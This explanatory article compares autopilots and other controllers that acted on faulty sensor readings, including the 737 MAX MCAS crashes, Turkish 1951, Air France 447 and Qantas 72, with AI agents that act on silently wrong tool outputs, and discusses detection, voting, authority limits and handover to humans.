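# Automated control systems acting on faulty sensor readings as precedent for AI agents

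## How controllers and AI agents depend on what they read

An automated control system measures something about the world and acts on the measurement without waiting for a person. Examples include thermostats, cruise controls, autopilots and the landing computers of spacecraft. These systems can only work as well as their measurements allow, and a sensor can fail while its output still looks normal. This happened before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, when flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

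AI agents depend on what they read in a similar way. An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading what they return. The tool may be a search engine, a database, a file system or an airline's booking service. When a tool returns a false result in the expected format, the agent is much like an autopilot with a bad sensor. Engineers have worked on the autopilot's problem for decades, and the question is how much of what they learned applies to agents.

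### The control loop and the agent loop

A control loop senses, computes, and acts, then repeats. A household thermostat measures the air temperature, compares it with the setting on the dial, and switches the heater on if the room is too cold. The heater warms the room, and the thermostat measures again. Engineers call this feedback, because the effect of the action comes back as the next measurement. Feedback lets a crude device do fairly precise work. A thermostat can hold a room near 20 degrees with no information about the walls or an open window, since their effects show up in the next reading.

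Now suppose the thermometer sticks at 15 degrees. The heater comes on and the room warms, but the reading stays at 15, so the heater keeps running for as long as it has power. The loop can no longer correct errors because heating the room doesn't change the reading. Aircraft and cars have far more elaborate controllers, with filters for noise and mathematical models of how the vehicle responds, but they can fail in the same way.

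*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the corresponding loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. Ordinary code around the model, called the *harness*, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final reply to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final reply. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The model requests a shell command that prints the file, the harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt, and the model continues from there. The turn ends with a message that the diagram is in place.

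An AI agent's tool output corresponds to a controller's sensor reading, though the match is loose in places. A thermostat senses with a thermometer and acts with a switch, whereas an agent does both through tool calls. For example, one shell command prints a file and another overwrites it. A thermostat also measures on a schedule, while an agent checks again only if the model makes another tool call.

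A simple thermostat acts only on the latest temperature, but old readings can also influence an AI agent. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so a tool result stays in the model's input until the conversation ends or the harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter version. A false result can therefore influence many later steps, even if the tool returned it only once and has worked correctly since.

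### Silent faults, loud faults and misused readings

A *loud* fault comes with an explicit sign, such as an error code or a timeout. If the README does not exist, for example, the shell returns an error message, which appears in the model's prompt. A *silent* fault is a wrong result that arrives in the expected form, as when the shell returns last month's copy of the file with nothing to mark it as old.

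*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports an experiment on how agents respond to two kinds of tool failure. In the loud failures, the call timed out, the tool had disappeared, or the tool rejected the call because a parameter had been renamed. In the quiet failures, the call succeeded but returned an altered value of the same type and shape, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing an item. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the loud trials and 58.8% of the quiet ones.

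Computer engineers had the distinction long before there were agents. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a vocabulary published in 2004, separate signalled failures from unsignalled ones. The signal comes from some mechanism that checks the service, and that mechanism can itself go wrong in two ways: it can raise a false alarm, or it can miss a real failure. (Their phrase "silent failure" means something else, a component that sends nothing at all. That is often easy to notice, because some other component is waiting for the output.)

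They also describe how one component's failure becomes an external fault for the component that receives its service. When a thermometer breaks, for example, the thermometer has failed and the heating controller has a fault in its input. A loud fault can become silent as it passes between components. For example, a price service might time out and the harness might substitute yesterday's stored price. The harness detected the timeout, but the model receives a well-formed number and no sign that anything went wrong.

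Some bad outcomes occur even when every sensor works. A thermometer directly above a radiator correctly measures the air there, but using that reading as the temperature of the room is a mistake. An agent can make the same kind of mistake by reading a currency tool's correct dollars-per-euro rate as euros per dollar, or by using the genuine accounts of a different company with the same name that a search tool returned. Replacing a broken thermometer fixes a faulty reading, but replacing the one above the radiator wouldn't help, nor would adding a second beside it, because the new thermometer would give the same reading.

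In 2008 an Airbus A330, flying as Qantas flight 72, pitched down suddenly after a unit that supplied flight data to other computers began to send false values. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), many of these values arose when the unit's processor gave the value of one quantity the label of another. An airspeed labelled as an angle, for example, would be a correct number but a false reading, and a silent fault for the computer that received it.

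### Terms for dependence and defence

*Single-source dependence* means that an action rests on one reading, with no other source that could contradict it. It is an extreme case, because dependence comes in degrees. Avižienis and colleagues define the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's, ranging from total (any failure of B makes A fail) to none. They define trust as accepted dependence and add that the acceptance can be unthinking. By that definition, a developer who connects an agent to one database and provides no way to handle wrong answers has trusted the database, even if nobody deliberately decided to.

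How much harm a false reading can do depends on the *authority* of the system that acts on it, meaning how large an action the system may take in response to an input and how often it may repeat that action. An agent that may refund at most 20 dollars at a time still has a great deal of authority if nothing limits the number of refunds. Bolin remarks that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex's harness gives the model a description of which folders it may write to, what network access it has and when it must ask the user for permission. The sandbox behind those restrictions covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits, so one agent's authority can vary from tool to tool.

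A *validity flag* is a mark sent with a reading that indicates whether the receiver should use it. One data format common on airliners reserves two bits of each numeric message for the flag, with settings for normal operation, a failure warning, a test, and no computed data. Agents have rough equivalents in the exit codes of shell commands and the status codes of web services. A flag's weakness is that the device under suspicion usually sets it, and "valid" then means only that the device's own tests found nothing. On Qantas 72, the faulty unit flagged its inertial data, such as the aircraft's pitch, as invalid, but sent false spikes in airspeed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) as valid data. The ATSB found that the unit had built-in tests for almost every potential problem, but none that could detect this one in the air data.

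In a *plausibility check*, the receiver tests whether a reading could be true, given its range, its rate of change, or its agreement with other quantities. An indoor temperature of 400 degrees fails on range, and a jump from 19 to 35 degrees within a second fails on rate of change. The stuck thermometer would pass both tests, but its reading of 15 degrees is inconsistent with six hours of heating. Kraishan's examples of what an agent might notice fit the same pattern: a fuel level above the tank's capacity, a list missing an item it had a moment ago, and a stock symbol that does not match the company in the request. No check of this kind catches a value that is wrong but believable, such as a reading of 18 degrees in a room that is at 20.

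*Voting* combines several readings of the same quantity so that one bad reading has little or no effect. The usual method is to take the median, which is the middle value when the readings are sorted. If the readings are 19, 20 and 55 degrees, the median is 20, while the average is about 31. The median would still be 20 if the highest reading were 5,500 instead of 55.

That protection fails if two of the three sensors are wrong in the same direction. In a *common-cause failure*, one event or shared flaw makes several supposedly independent channels wrong together. For example, three thermometers on the same sunny wall can all read too high, or three websites can copy the same mistaken press release. Avižienis and colleagues write that faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors, which the detection mechanism cannot tell apart. They note that unrelated faults sometimes produce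 similar errors too, so separate origins do not fully guarantee protection.

A *safe state* is the condition a system falls back to when it no longer trusts its inputs. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, the aim of isolating and recovering from a fault is continued operation or safe shutdown. Which of these is possible depends on the machine. A thermostat can switch the heater off, although in a hard winter that may burst the pipes. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its automation has to carry on in some reduced form or hand control to the pilots. An AI agent can often stop and ask the user what to do. For example, a turn in Codex may end with a question. But if an agent stops halfway through a series of payments, it leaves some of them made and the rest outstanding.

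### Four parts of the question

Whether a defence carries over from controllers to agents is really four questions, and the answers need not agree.

To detect a fault, a person or program needs grounds for thinking that a reading is wrong. For a temperature, the grounds may be physical, because rooms do not warm by 16 degrees in a second. Many tool outputs, such as telephone numbers, have no such limits, so a wrong one looks the same as a right one.

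Can the bad source be identified? If one thermometer gives 15 degrees and another gives 21, it is clear that something is wrong and unclear which thermometer to blame. A third reading of 21 points to the first thermometer, provided the other two do not share a flaw. IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control, likewise keeps detection apart from *isolation*, the step that determines the kind and location of a fault. (Confusingly, IFAC uses "identification" for working out a fault's size and how it varies over time.)

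Systems differ in who decides how to respond to a faulty reading. A thermostat follows a rule that an engineer wrote in advance. On an airliner, the decision may pass from the computers to the crew. With an AI agent, it can fall to the model, the harness or the user. If the model decides, it has to judge the false result when that result is already in its prompt. A harness can reject a value before the model receives it, but only if someone has written a rule that covers the case. The user may know the right answer at once, or may have delegated the task specifically to avoid looking.

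Detecting a bad reading is of limited use without something better to act on. A controller may keep using the last good temperature reading for a short time, which is reasonable because temperatures change slowly. But an AI agent cannot use a search engine's last good answer in place of the answer to a new question.

Kraishan scores agents separately on similar stages: whether they noticed the fault, changed their next action, and still reached the expected end state. An agent that never noticed the fault and one that noticed it but found no way around it both fail the task, but they need different fixes.

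### What each kind of evidence can establish

The evidence on these questions comes from accident reports, theory, engineering standards, service records and experiments. An accident report can show how one failure unfolded, from the false reading to the damage, and which defences were missing or failed. Theory can show what a defence guarantees if its assumptions hold, such as that sensors err independently of one another. A standard can show what an industry expects of its designers, which is good evidence of engineering judgement but weaker evidence that the measures work.

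Investigators can use service records to estimate roughly how often a fault occurs. The ATSB counted three known cases of the Qantas 72 data fault in more than 128 million hours of operation, though a silent fault that does no harm may never be counted. Experimenters can measure what a fault changes by introducing it deliberately and comparing the outcome with fault-free runs. Kraishan did this in 1,920 trials with six models, in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading interface and a travel-booking service, but the design gives no estimate of how often real tools return wrong values.

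## Investigations of single-sensor accidents: the Boeing 737 MAX and Turkish Airlines 1951

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose that turn to line up with the passing air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, one vane gave a false high reading while the other worked normally. The flight software used only the false reading, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, an earlier 737 model, crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 after its autothrottle, which sets engine power, relied on a false reading from one of two altimeters.

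### What MCAS was for and how it worked

The software on the MAX was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than the previous model's and sit higher and farther forward. In tight turns and close to a stall (when the air meets the wing at too steep an angle and the wing loses lift), these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS made the column feel heavier by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing also needed the MAX to handle enough like the previous model for pilots to switch to it without simulator training.

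MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps (wing panels extended for takeoff and landing) up. Only one of the aircraft's two flight control computers ran MCAS on each flight, and it read only the vane on its own side. The computers alternated between flights, starting with the left one after each power-up. A bad left vane could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not affect it on the next.

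When the angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. The movement could reach 2.5 degrees at low speed but only 0.65 degrees at high speed, where the same movement has a stronger effect. A full low-speed movement took about nine seconds. Once the angle of attack fell again, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its earlier position.

Pilots can also adjust the stabiliser with electric trim switches on the control wheel. Using these switches stopped or reversed an MCAS movement, but it also reset MCAS, which moved the stabiliser again if the reading was still high five seconds later. If a pilot never used the switches, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only once. Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully reverse each movement. If a pilot reversed only part of one, the next began with the stabiliser already set too far nose-down,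 because MCAS took no account of the stabiliser's position.

Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. On other 737s, pulling back cuts off any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled that cutout while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to push the nose down while the pilot pulled up.

### Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft had sensor trouble for almost three weeks before it crashed. Its original left angle-of-attack sensor had a wiring fault that appeared at low temperatures. The computer that processed the sensor's signal detected the fault, logged the message "Angle of Attack Signal is Out of Range", and showed warning flags on the captain's display in place of speed and altitude. Engineers reset circuit breakers and the tests then passed, but the flags kept coming back. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor.

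The replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. A test after installation should have revealed the error. The engineer did not have the recommended test equipment and used an approved alternative, moving the vane by hand to three positions and checking the value at each. KNKT could not establish that this test had succeeded, because the engineer had recorded no values and the photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft. When US investigators and Boeing later tried the same test on a sensor deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees, it exposed the error. The original sensor's fault had been noticeable, but the aircraft's built-in test found nothing wrong with the replacement because its wiring was sound.

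On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. They then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor and landed safely. The captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, but did not report the stall warning, the use of the cutout switches or the difficulty of controlling the aircraft. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure sensing equipment, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft for its next flight.

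Flight 610 took off early the following morning. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started and continued for most of the flight. The aircraft uses angle of attack to correct its speed and altitude readings, so the captain's readings were wrong too. At one point his altimeter showed 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. The crew saw several apparent faults, and nothing in the cockpit indicated that the faults had a single cause.

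MCAS first activated when the flaps came up, and moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again, which happened to disable MCAS. After the flaps came up a second time, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes, by a count of entries in KNKT's timeline. The captain trimmed back after each activation and roughly held his altitude. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer, who had been busy with a checklist for unreliable airspeed, trimmed in shorter bursts. The trim setting fell from 5.4 degrees to 0.3 in less than a minute. He ended up pulling on the column with over 100 pounds of force, though the regulations allow a maximum of 75 for a short two-handed pull. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

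The pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the training. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser would have cut off MCAS, as it had on the previous flight. But the pilots had to recognise that the procedure applied, while MCAS was stopping and starting and several other alarms were going off.

The aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the vanes. Boeing required the message "AOA DISAGREE" to appear whenever the two readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned a correction for 2020. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, and its checklist required no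 action from the crew, but it might have led the engineers in Jakarta to the sensor that their colleague had just replaced.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack vane had worked normally during the takeoff run. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the left reading then jumped to 74.5 degrees in under a second, while the right reading stayed near 15 degrees.

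After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines how to respond to this kind of failure, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches. But the stabiliser was already far out of position, the aircraft was flying very fast, and the crew could not correct the trim with the manual wheel. The flight data suggest that they reconnected the electric trim. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

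The Ethiopian final report of 2022 attributed the false reading to an electrical fault and blamed MCAS for the accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board and its French counterpart, the BEA, agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but thought the report gave too little weight to the crew's actions, including leaving the engines at takeoff power. The American investigators also believed that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the vane. These disagreements matter more for maintenance and training than for the design of MCAS, which would have acted on the false reading in either case.

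### How the safety assessment allowed one sensor

Aircraft designers grade a possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, depending on its consequences. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly the designers must analyse it. Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as major, meaning it could make the aircraft harder to control and give the crew more work. According to KNKT, a major failure is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a hazardous one must be rarer than once in 10 million. Meeting the stricter limit generally requires two sensors.

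The major grade also meant that Boeing did not have to carry out two detailed analyses. The first, a failure modes and effects analysis, examines what would happen if each part of a system failed. KNKT argues that this analysis could have exposed the dependence on a single vane. The second, a fault tree analysis, starts from a bad outcome and traces the combinations of failures that could lead to it.

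Boeing based its grade on the assumption that pilots would notice the unwanted movement, respond within three seconds and trim away the force on the column. In simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a stick shaker or conflicting speeds. Boeing's engineers and pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to cancel each movement in full. On both Lion Air flights, the crews pulled back on the column as expected but did not consistently trim away the force.

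In the first assessment, in 2012, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. It kept the major grade because it considered high-speed flight more dangerous, and the limit there had barely changed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about what Boeing tested at low speed. One passage records a simulator evaluation up to the full limit, with a rating of minor, but the analysis concludes that no simulation reached 2.5 degrees.

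MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, but nothing limited the number of movements, so even a thorough test of one movement would have understated the system's authority. On Lion Air 610, the stabiliser moved by about five degrees in the last minute, twice the supposed maximum, even though the first officer was trimming in the opposite direction.

KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the accident. Each aircraft has two angle-of-attack vanes, so one failure in that time is a rate of one per million sensor hours. That rate is acceptable for a failure classed as major but ten times too high for one classed as hazardous. A single event is weak evidence for a rate, though, and the 737's longer record is better. Boeing reported 25 stick shaker activations, mostly due to angle-of-attack failures, in over 240 million flight hours,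 or roughly one per 10 million. That count leaves out failures that did not set off the stick shaker, but it suggests that Boeing misjudged the consequences of a failure more than its likelihood. US rules require any failure that would prevent a safe landing to be "extremely improbable", and no ordinary vane is that reliable by itself.

### The redesign: detection and authority

The US regulator grounded the MAX after the second crash and approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. The redesign adds ways to detect false readings and limits what MCAS can do if one goes undetected.

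The main change for detecting faults is that each flight control computer now compares the readings from both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. According to the FAA, Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The comparison cannot identify which vane is wrong, but it doesn't have to, because switching MCAS off is an acceptable response. Tests by Boeing and the regulator found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS.

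If the readings are close enough, the computer takes the median of the left reading, the right reading, and the previous median. The median can rise only if both vanes read higher than the previous one. For example, if the previous median was 2 degrees and the vanes now read 6 and 2, the median stays at 2. Boeing added this step to protect against a vane whose reading oscillates by a small amount. Boeing also made the disagreement alert for the pilots work on every MAX, with or without the optional display.

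Three other changes limit authority:

- MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. Using the trim switches pauses it but no longer resets it.
- All the nose-down movement in one such event, including any that follows a pause, can add up to no more than 2.5 degrees.
- If repeated events move the stabiliser too far from where it was at the first activation, MCAS switches off. The limit leaves the pilots enough control to hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

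Boeing's new limits restrict repeated movements and total movement, the two areas where the old design was flawed. A single movement can still reach 2.5 degrees at low speed, because MCAS needs that much to work there.

The vane comparison would almost certainly have prevented both crashes, because the readings differed by about 21 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other. The limit on repetition would probably have saved Lion Air 610 even without the comparison, since the captain recovered from the first full movement. If both vanes gave the same false reading, the comparison would not detect the error, but the limit would still allow MCAS only one movement for each apparent rise in the angle.

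In the new design, MCAS can still run on a single sensor. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one vane, MCAS continues with the other and has no second reading to compare it with. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS would then be limited to one movement. More broadly, the FAA required that safety after a stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

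### Turkish Airlines 1951

A more ordinary automated system had caused a similar accident nine years before Lion Air 610. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with a faulty left radio altimeter. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the left altimeter's reading dropped suddenly from about 1,950 feet to minus 8 feet, while the right altimeter's reading stayed correct.

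The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter unless the aircraft's systems detected a fault in it, in which case it switched to the right one. The systems did not detect this fault, so the autothrottle responded as if the aircraft were about to touch down and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, so it continued to follow the normal descent path. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on that path.

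Idle power looked normal to the crew at first because they had joined the descent path from above and needed to lose both height and speed. The engines stayed at idle for about 100 seconds, and the speed fell to 83 knots, well below the 144 the crew had selected. When the stick shaker warned of a stall, the first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back. By the time the crew applied full power, the aircraft was too low to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

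Closing the throttles is correct at touchdown but dangerous several hundred feet up, and the autothrottle could do it based on a single altimeter's reading. It could also undo a pilot's correction, much as MCAS did. Because airline pilots use autothrottles every day, the case weakens the idea that the MAX crashes were solely the result of an unfamiliar system that Boeing had left out of the manual.

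### Would a range check have prevented the MAX crashes?

A common criticism of Boeing is that a few lines of code to reject impossible angles would have prevented both MAX crashes, which is plausible for Ethiopian 302. The sensor reading was 74.5 degrees, an impossible angle of attack for an airliner climbing normally after takeoff, so a simple range check could have rejected it. A limit on the rate of change could also have caught the jump. After rejecting the value, the software would still have had to disable MCAS or switch to the other vane to prevent the crash.

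On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a range check might have missed the fault, because a radio altimeter can correctly read slightly below zero on the ground. A rate check would have been more useful, since no aircraft descends nearly 2,000 feet in an instant.

Neither a limit on plausible readings nor a check for sudden jumps would have worked reliably on Lion Air 610. At one moment in the flight, the left angle-of-attack vane read 18 degrees and the right one read minus 3. An angle of 18 degrees is high but possible, and a limit strict enough to reject such readings could have disabled MCAS at the high angles where Boeing designed it to act. The error was present from the takeoff run onwards, so there was no sudden jump to detect. A check for a frozen sensor would also have failed, because the vane still moved with the airflow but read about 21 degrees too high throughout.

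Comparing the vanes would have exposed the error, and so would checking the reading against the aircraft's motion. In steady flight with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the nose's angle above the horizon minus the climb angle. Shortly after MCAS first activated, the nose was 3 degrees up and the aircraft was climbing at about 1,500 feet per minute, at a little over 300 knots. Those figures give a climb angle of nearly 3 degrees and an angle of attack close to zero. The estimate is rough, particularly in a turn or in gusty air, but an error of 21 degrees is large enough to stand out. Researchers have proposed replacing the logic of MCAS with more careful versions of this calculation.

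## Investigations of accidents with redundant sensors: Air France 447, Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829

Airbus airliners have three angle-of-attack sensors and three airspeed probes, and their computers compare the readings throughout the flight. This comparison should prevent one bad sensor from pushing the nose down, as happened on the 737 MAX, but a single faulty unit did so on a Qantas A330 in 2008, and two frozen sensors did so on a Lufthansa A321 in 2014. In 2009 all three airspeed probes on an Air France A330 gave false readings within seconds of each other, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic.

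### How the A330 votes on airspeed

An aircraft's airspeed is calculated from two pressures. A forward-facing tube called a Pitot probe measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the pressure of the surrounding air. The bigger the difference, the higher the speed. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigation of the Air France crash, the A330 has three Pitot probes. Each has its own heating controller and feeds its own air data unit, which calculates airspeed independently of the other two units.

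The flight control computers, which move the aircraft's control surfaces, combine the three speeds into one, normally by taking the median. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two then drift too far apart, the computers reject both and switch to a reduced mode called *alternate law*. In alternate law the pilots have only a stall warning, whereas in the normal mode the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

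A separate monitor checks the voted speed and switches the controls to alternate law if that speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. Suppose the true speed is 275 knots and one probe's reading drops to 60. The median is still 275, so the fault has no effect. If a second probe's reading then drops to 100, the median becomes 100 and the correct reading of 275 is the furthest from it, so a comparison of the three readings could reject the only good one. The monitor can still detect the fault, because no airliner loses 175 knots in a second.

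The autopilot and autothrust run on different computers, which also drive the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on each pilot's display that show where to steer. These computers make their own comparison of the air data units and need at least two valid ones. If fewer than two are valid, the autopilot and autothrust disconnect and the guidance bars disappear.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were in charge. The aircraft then flew into cloud that probably contained a high concentration of ice crystals.

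Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a Pitot probe but can enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them, they pile up inside, and the measured pressure and calculated speed fall. In BEA's worked example, a blocked probe makes the indicated speed drop from the correct 272 knots to 97. Because the aircraft calculates wind from its airspeed and ground speed, a 30-knot headwind also appears as a 249-knot tailwind. The blockage usually clears by itself within a minute or two.

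Shortly after 2:10 am, the airspeed readings from the first officer's and captain's probes fell within about a second of each other. With two of the three readings low, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls went into alternate law. About three seconds later, the standby probe's reading fell, the autothrust disconnected, and the guidance bars disappeared.

This was a common-cause failure. Separate probes, heaters and computers protect against a broken heater or a faulty computer, but all three probes were in the same cloud. Assuming that the probes fail independently would have put the chance of losing all three within four seconds at almost zero.

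Air France 447's computers detected the inconsistent airspeed readings almost immediately, stopped using them and handed control to the pilots while the aircraft was still flying normally. This contradicts a common account of the crash, in which the automation relied on the false speeds and flew the aircraft into a stall. In BEA's simulation, without any inputs from the co-pilot at the controls, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

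Instead, he raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously, and he applied full thrust but kept pulling the nose up. The captain's speed display had been wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three speeds agreed again about a minute after the first one fell. But the aircraft was already entering a stall, and neither co-pilot recognised it. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

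BEA studied thirteen other cases of unreliable airspeed on cruising A330s and A340s. The autopilot disconnected in all thirteen, but the autothrust stayed on in two of them, and recorded engine speeds fluctuated between 48% and 100%.

### Handover after detection

The computers on flight 447 detected the fault and stopped acting on it, but the handover to the crew went badly. The BEA's human factors working group listed what a crew needs when a sudden fault requires them to step in. The signs of the fault must be believable and strong enough to interrupt whatever the pilots are doing. The pilots must be able to identify the problem quickly, and must have practised the first actions until they are automatic. Nothing else in the cockpit should suggest a different response.

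The autopilot's disconnection set off a loud alarm, which got the crew's attention. Eleven seconds later, the co-pilot who was not flying said that they had lost the speeds. He then read out alerts from the central screen in no particular order, including the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law. These were consequences of the blocked probes, and reading them out did not help the crew find the right response.

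The response to unreliable airspeed is to switch off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust from memory, which keeps the aircraft flying safely without any airspeed reading. The Air France crew never did this. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in the simulator during the previous year's training, but BEA concluded that they did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure.

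The crew of Air France 447 did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and the BEA found no sign that any of the other thirteen crews it studied had done so. In a wider comparison of seventeen events, some crews said that the numerous warnings made it hard to choose a procedure. Others, certain that their speeds were wrong, thought a procedure titled "unreliable airspeed" was for cases of doubt.

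The guidance bars may have made matters worse, though the recordings cannot show whether the co-pilot was following them. The bars come back automatically once readings from two air data units have agreed for about a second, unless the crew has switched them off. Nobody on flight 447 had, and the bars disappeared and reappeared several times. By BEA's reconstruction, they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute during one ten-second spell and 1,400 feet per minute during most of the following minute. The autopilot had disconnected because of bad data, yet the same computers were now displaying guidance to climb.

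Crews re-engaged an autopilot during seven of the other thirteen events, and in two of those seven, the two speed readings agreed with each other but were both wrong.

In all thirteen events for which BEA had enough data, the crews kept control, and altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet, apart from several deliberate descents. Many crews simply held a normal cruise attitude. The events are not a random sample, but they show that crews usually survived this kind of handover, and that they did so by improvising sensibly, since none appears to have followed the procedure meant to make it safe.

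The ATSB found a similar weakness when it investigated a flight on which blocked drain holes had trapped water in the Pitot probes. All three airspeeds were wrong at various times during takeoff and climb. The automatic systems detected this and disconnected, but the pilots did not notice the false speeds. Space on the screen was limited, and other alerts initially pushed the instruction to compare the three displays out of view. The aircraft landed safely.

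### The stall warning that stopped

The captain of flight 447 returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the stall warning, which had been sounding for 54 seconds, stopped. The aircraft was still deep in a stall, falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees, so the warning should have continued.

A plausibility rule had silenced the stall warning. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the aircraft's systems treat the angle-of-attack values as invalid, and the warning cannot sound. The rule is sensible because an angle-of-attack vane needs strong airflow to line up with, and without it the vane can point in any direction and set off false alarms.

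On flight 447, however, the air was meeting the aircraft from far below the nose, and a forward-facing Pitot probe measures such a flow poorly. The measured speeds fell below 60 knots even though the aircraft was moving much faster. At the end of the recording, it was descending at 108 knots and moving forward over the sea at 107, a combined speed of about 150 knots if wind is ignored. The rule's designers had taken a very low measured airspeed to mean that the vanes could not be trusted, but on this flight it was a symptom of the stall that the vanes were correctly measuring.

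When the co-pilot pushed the nose down, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid again, and the stall warning came back. Anyone judging by the warning might have concluded that pushing forward was the mistake. The pattern was not perfectly consistent, because BEA connected two of the warning's ten returns in the last few minutes with nose-up inputs. But the pilots had little else to go by. The A330 did not display the angle of attack, and silence from the warning could mean either that there was no stall or that the system lacked the valid speed readings it needed to detect one.

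False airspeeds had probably interfered with the stall warning earlier as well. The angle of attack at which it sounds depends on Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. In cruise the warning sounds when the angle is only about 1.5 degrees above normal, but the margin is much larger at low speed. When ice blocked all three airspeed probes, the calculated Mach numbers dropped and the trigger angle rose to about 10 degrees. BEA thinks this cut short two stall warnings in the first seconds of the emergency. The warning depended on the airspeed probes as well as the angle-of-attack sensors, even though the two were supposed to be independent.

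### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send spikes, or brief false values. The other two units worked normally throughout. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received many warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft's nose down to about 8.4 degrees below the horizon.

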